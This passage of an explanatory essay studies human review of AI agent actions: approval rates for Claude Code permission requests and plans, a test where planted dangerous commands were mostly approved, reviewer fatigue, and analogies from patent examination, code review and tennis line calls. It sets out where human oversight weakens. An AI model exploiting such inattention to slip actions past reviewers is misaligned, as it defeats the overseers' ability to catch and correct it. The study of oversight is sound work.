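Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long reviews take, how often reviewers disagree with the agent and whether they ask for more evidence when the stakes rise. They also recommend planting errors, auditing past decisions, giving reviewers breaks, rotating them between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approval. They warn that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to game it.

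Some of these measures are ambiguous. Review times may fall because reviewers are tired, but they should also fall if the planner has become more reliable. Planted errors are more informative because the company knows the right verdict.

### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask users for permission to run a command or present a whole plan for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans.

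The difference is roughly what you would expect if people read more closely when more depends on their decision. A plan usually settles more than a single command does, and it can differ from what the user wanted in more ways. Some people may also reject a plan just to ask for changes. The 39% figure suggests that many users don't approve plans automatically, but it doesn't show whether they reject the right ones.

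Anthropic takes the 97% figure as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex. That may be true, but a careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same approval rate. Suppose 20 out of every 1,000 requests are dangerous and the payoffs are the same as for the database plan, +10 and −100:

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests rejected | Safe requests rejected | Approval rate | Decision quality |
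|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 18 of 20 | 12 of 980 | 97% | 9.48 |
| Rejects 3% at random | 0.6 of 20 | 29.4 of 980 | 97% | 7.57 |
| Approves everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 100% | 7.80 |

Rejecting requests at random is worse than approving everything. Careful reading is worth 1.68 units more per request than approving everything. If the effort of reading exceeds that gain, approving everything is the sensible policy, even if it looks negligent.

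To tell rational trust from neglect, a company would need to know how common dangerous requests are. It could estimate this by having someone carefully check a random sample of requests, including approved ones. It would also need to know what share of dangerous requests and what share of safe ones its reviewers reject, how much effort they spend, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Accuracy also fell with fatigue in Turan's simulation, but the simulated reviewer started with perfect accuracy.

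If the testers rejected ordinary commands about as often as Claude Code's users do, they were only four or five times as likely to reject a dangerous command as an ordinary one. They were probably paying some attention, but very little.

They also had little reason to review more carefully, since they were working in a test environment with none of their own data at risk. People who reached 50 requests may have differed from those who didn't, so fatigue might not explain the whole decline. Anthropic published the figures to justify making the automated check the default, but it still recommends that people manually review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include the database migration.

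### How approval changes with experience

People give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

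Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This would be a sensible way to save attention if problems are visible in time, but it wouldn't help with a command that deletes the old tables in a second.

The rise in interruptions doesn't prove that oversight is good. In a sample of interruptions, people stepped in 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or corrections, but 17% of the time because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone who approves every command has less need to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more to begin with.

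Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This matches the predicted effect of a falling flaw rate, although other things may have changed over those months.

Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks may matter more, which is a reason to watch them more closely, but they also have more steps, so approving every step takes more effort. The theory therefore allows human involvement to rise or fall with complexity, depending on whether the stakes or the effort grow faster.

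### Patent examiners with less time

The work of US patent examiners is quite similar to approving a plan. They read an application, search for earlier inventions and must grant the patent unless they can give grounds for rejecting it. On average, they spend 19 hours on each application.

The Patent Office expects examiners to work faster after each promotion. In artificial intelligence, for example, the time allowed falls from 45.1 hours per application at one of the lower grades to 23.4 at a senior one. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, used these promotions to study the effect of time pressure. Using data on 1.4 million applications and about 9,000 examiners, they compared each examiner's work across grades. Supervisors assign most applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners don't just get better applications.

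Cutting examiners' time by about half raised the patent grant rate, which averaged 68% over the whole period, by 9 to 19 percentage points. This fits the theory, because an examiner who finds nothing wrong has to grant the patent, so less searching leads to more approvals even if the applications are no better.

Obviousness also fell by 4.4 percentage points as a share of examiners' grounds for rejection. To show that an invention is obvious, an examiner usually has to combine several earlier documents, whereas a single document can show that it isn't new. Under time pressure, examiners seem to cut back on checks that require combining several facts. A reviewer who did the same with the database plan could miss that the deletion comes before the backup test.

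Frakes and Wasserman couldn't directly check whether the extra patents were invalid, but they found that owners were less likely to pay to renew patents from examiners with less time. The share of patents renewed after four years fell by about 22 percentage points between the lowest and highest examiner grades studied. This suggests the patents were less valuable, but a valid patent may still not be worth renewing.

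Promotion can also bring less supervision, since examiners at the highest grades can sign off on their own decisions. Less supervision can't easily explain the whole pattern, because grant rates also rose after earlier promotions that didn't formally change it. When examiners stayed at the top grade, their grant rate eventually fell by about 7 points. They seem to have become better at finding grounds for rejection in the same hours. This is more encouraging than Mitchell and colleagues' account, but patent examiners keep practicing because they do the searching themselves.

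These results don't prove that examiners should get more time. Many patents have little effect on anyone, so a thorough search for every application could cost more than the mistakes it prevents.

### Files at the bottom of the list

Programmers often review each other's code before adding it to a project. GitHub, a widely used site for sharing code, calls a set of proposed changes a pull request and lists the changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) studied 219,476 pull requests from 138 projects and found that files nearer the top received more comments. The correlation was modest (−0.20), but the pattern remained after they accounted for the size of the changes and whether a file was a test.

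Comments can't show whether reviewers neglected the later files, because those files might have had fewer problems. Fregnan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 106 people reviewed five files. The first and last files each had a planted defect, and some people saw those two files swapped.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| A condition that leaves out one case | 34 of 56 people (61%) | 18 of 50 people (36%) |
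| A missing "break" command | 26 of 50 people (52%) | 24 of 56 people (43%) |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. On average, people had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

Rational inattention doesn't explain this result, because swapping the files changed only their positions, and the same defect was just as important at the bottom as at the top. Someone running out of time or energy may have good reason to skip a file, but it should be the one where a flaw is least likely or least harmful, rather than the last one alphabetically. About three quarters of participants said that position had not affected whether they found each defect.

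Fregnan and colleagues suggest that review tools could put the most problematic files first. In the database plan, the deletion comes in step 11 of 12, where a tired reader is likely to miss it. The steps have to happen in order, but a summary for the reviewer could start with the deletion.

### Umpires who can be overruled

In most jobs, nobody knows how many mistakes a reviewer has made. Professional tennis is an exception because a camera system called Hawk-Eye records where the ball lands, to within a few millimeters on average. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge an official's call and have Hawk-Eye settle it in front of the crowd. Although here a computer checks a person's decision, rather than a person checking an AI's plan, the official is in a similar position to a reviewer who knows that someone may overrule their verdict.

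In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared 109 matches from before these challenges with 589 matches played under the new rules. Before the change, officials wrongly called "in" on about 25% of balls that landed less than 20 mm outside the line. That rate rose by 8.6 percentage points under the new rules. For balls that landed less than 20 mm inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. They found no sign that officials had become less accurate overall, as they might have if they relied on the computer to catch their mistakes.

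A likely reason is that the two mistakes now had different consequences. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the point is over. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start an argument.

Under the approval threshold from earlier sections, if both mistakes are equally bad, an official should call "in" whenever the ball is more likely in than out. If a wrong "out" call becomes one and a half times as bad as a wrong "in" call, the official should call "in" whenever the ball has more than a 40% chance of being in. Officials could therefore change which mistakes they make without watching the ball any more or less closely.

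Tournaments didn't adopt the system at random. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments that appeared in both periods, the difference between the changes on the two sides of the line shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. But they also found that within a match, officials moved away from whichever type of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed. This comparison doesn't depend on when tournaments adopted the system.

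Reviewers of AI plans may respond the same way. If they approve a bad plan, many people may hear about it, but a sound plan they reject usually doesn't run. A company that audits only approvals therefore gives its reviewers a reason to reject too many plans.

### Flaws that nobody found

Hawk-Eye recorded every ball, including those no player challenged, but records of other reviewers usually leave out the flaws everyone missed. In software, researchers often use later bug fixes as a sign that defects got through review, as *Does Order Matter?* (2026) does in studying code review. But programmers can fix a bug only after someone has noticed it, and a corrupt backup could go unnoticed for years if nobody needs to restore it.

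Incomplete records can badly distort a reviewer's prior. Suppose 5% of plans are flawed and a company approves them all unread, but only one flaw in five is ever discovered. Its records will show a flaw rate of 1%. Reviewers who trust the records will see little reason to start reading, and without reading they won't find the flaws the records miss.

A company can estimate some of what its reviewers miss by giving the same plans to two reviewers who work separately. Suppose one finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, and 6 of these flaws are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's flaws, so they probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 20. Together the two reviewers found 16, leaving about 4 that neither noticed. This works only if a flaw found by one reviewer is no more likely to be found by the other. If neither thinks to check which country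 a server is in, the estimate will leave out flaws of that kind.

The records have a similar gap for rejected plans, because the company seldom learns whether they would have worked. It could try some of them on a copy of the database.
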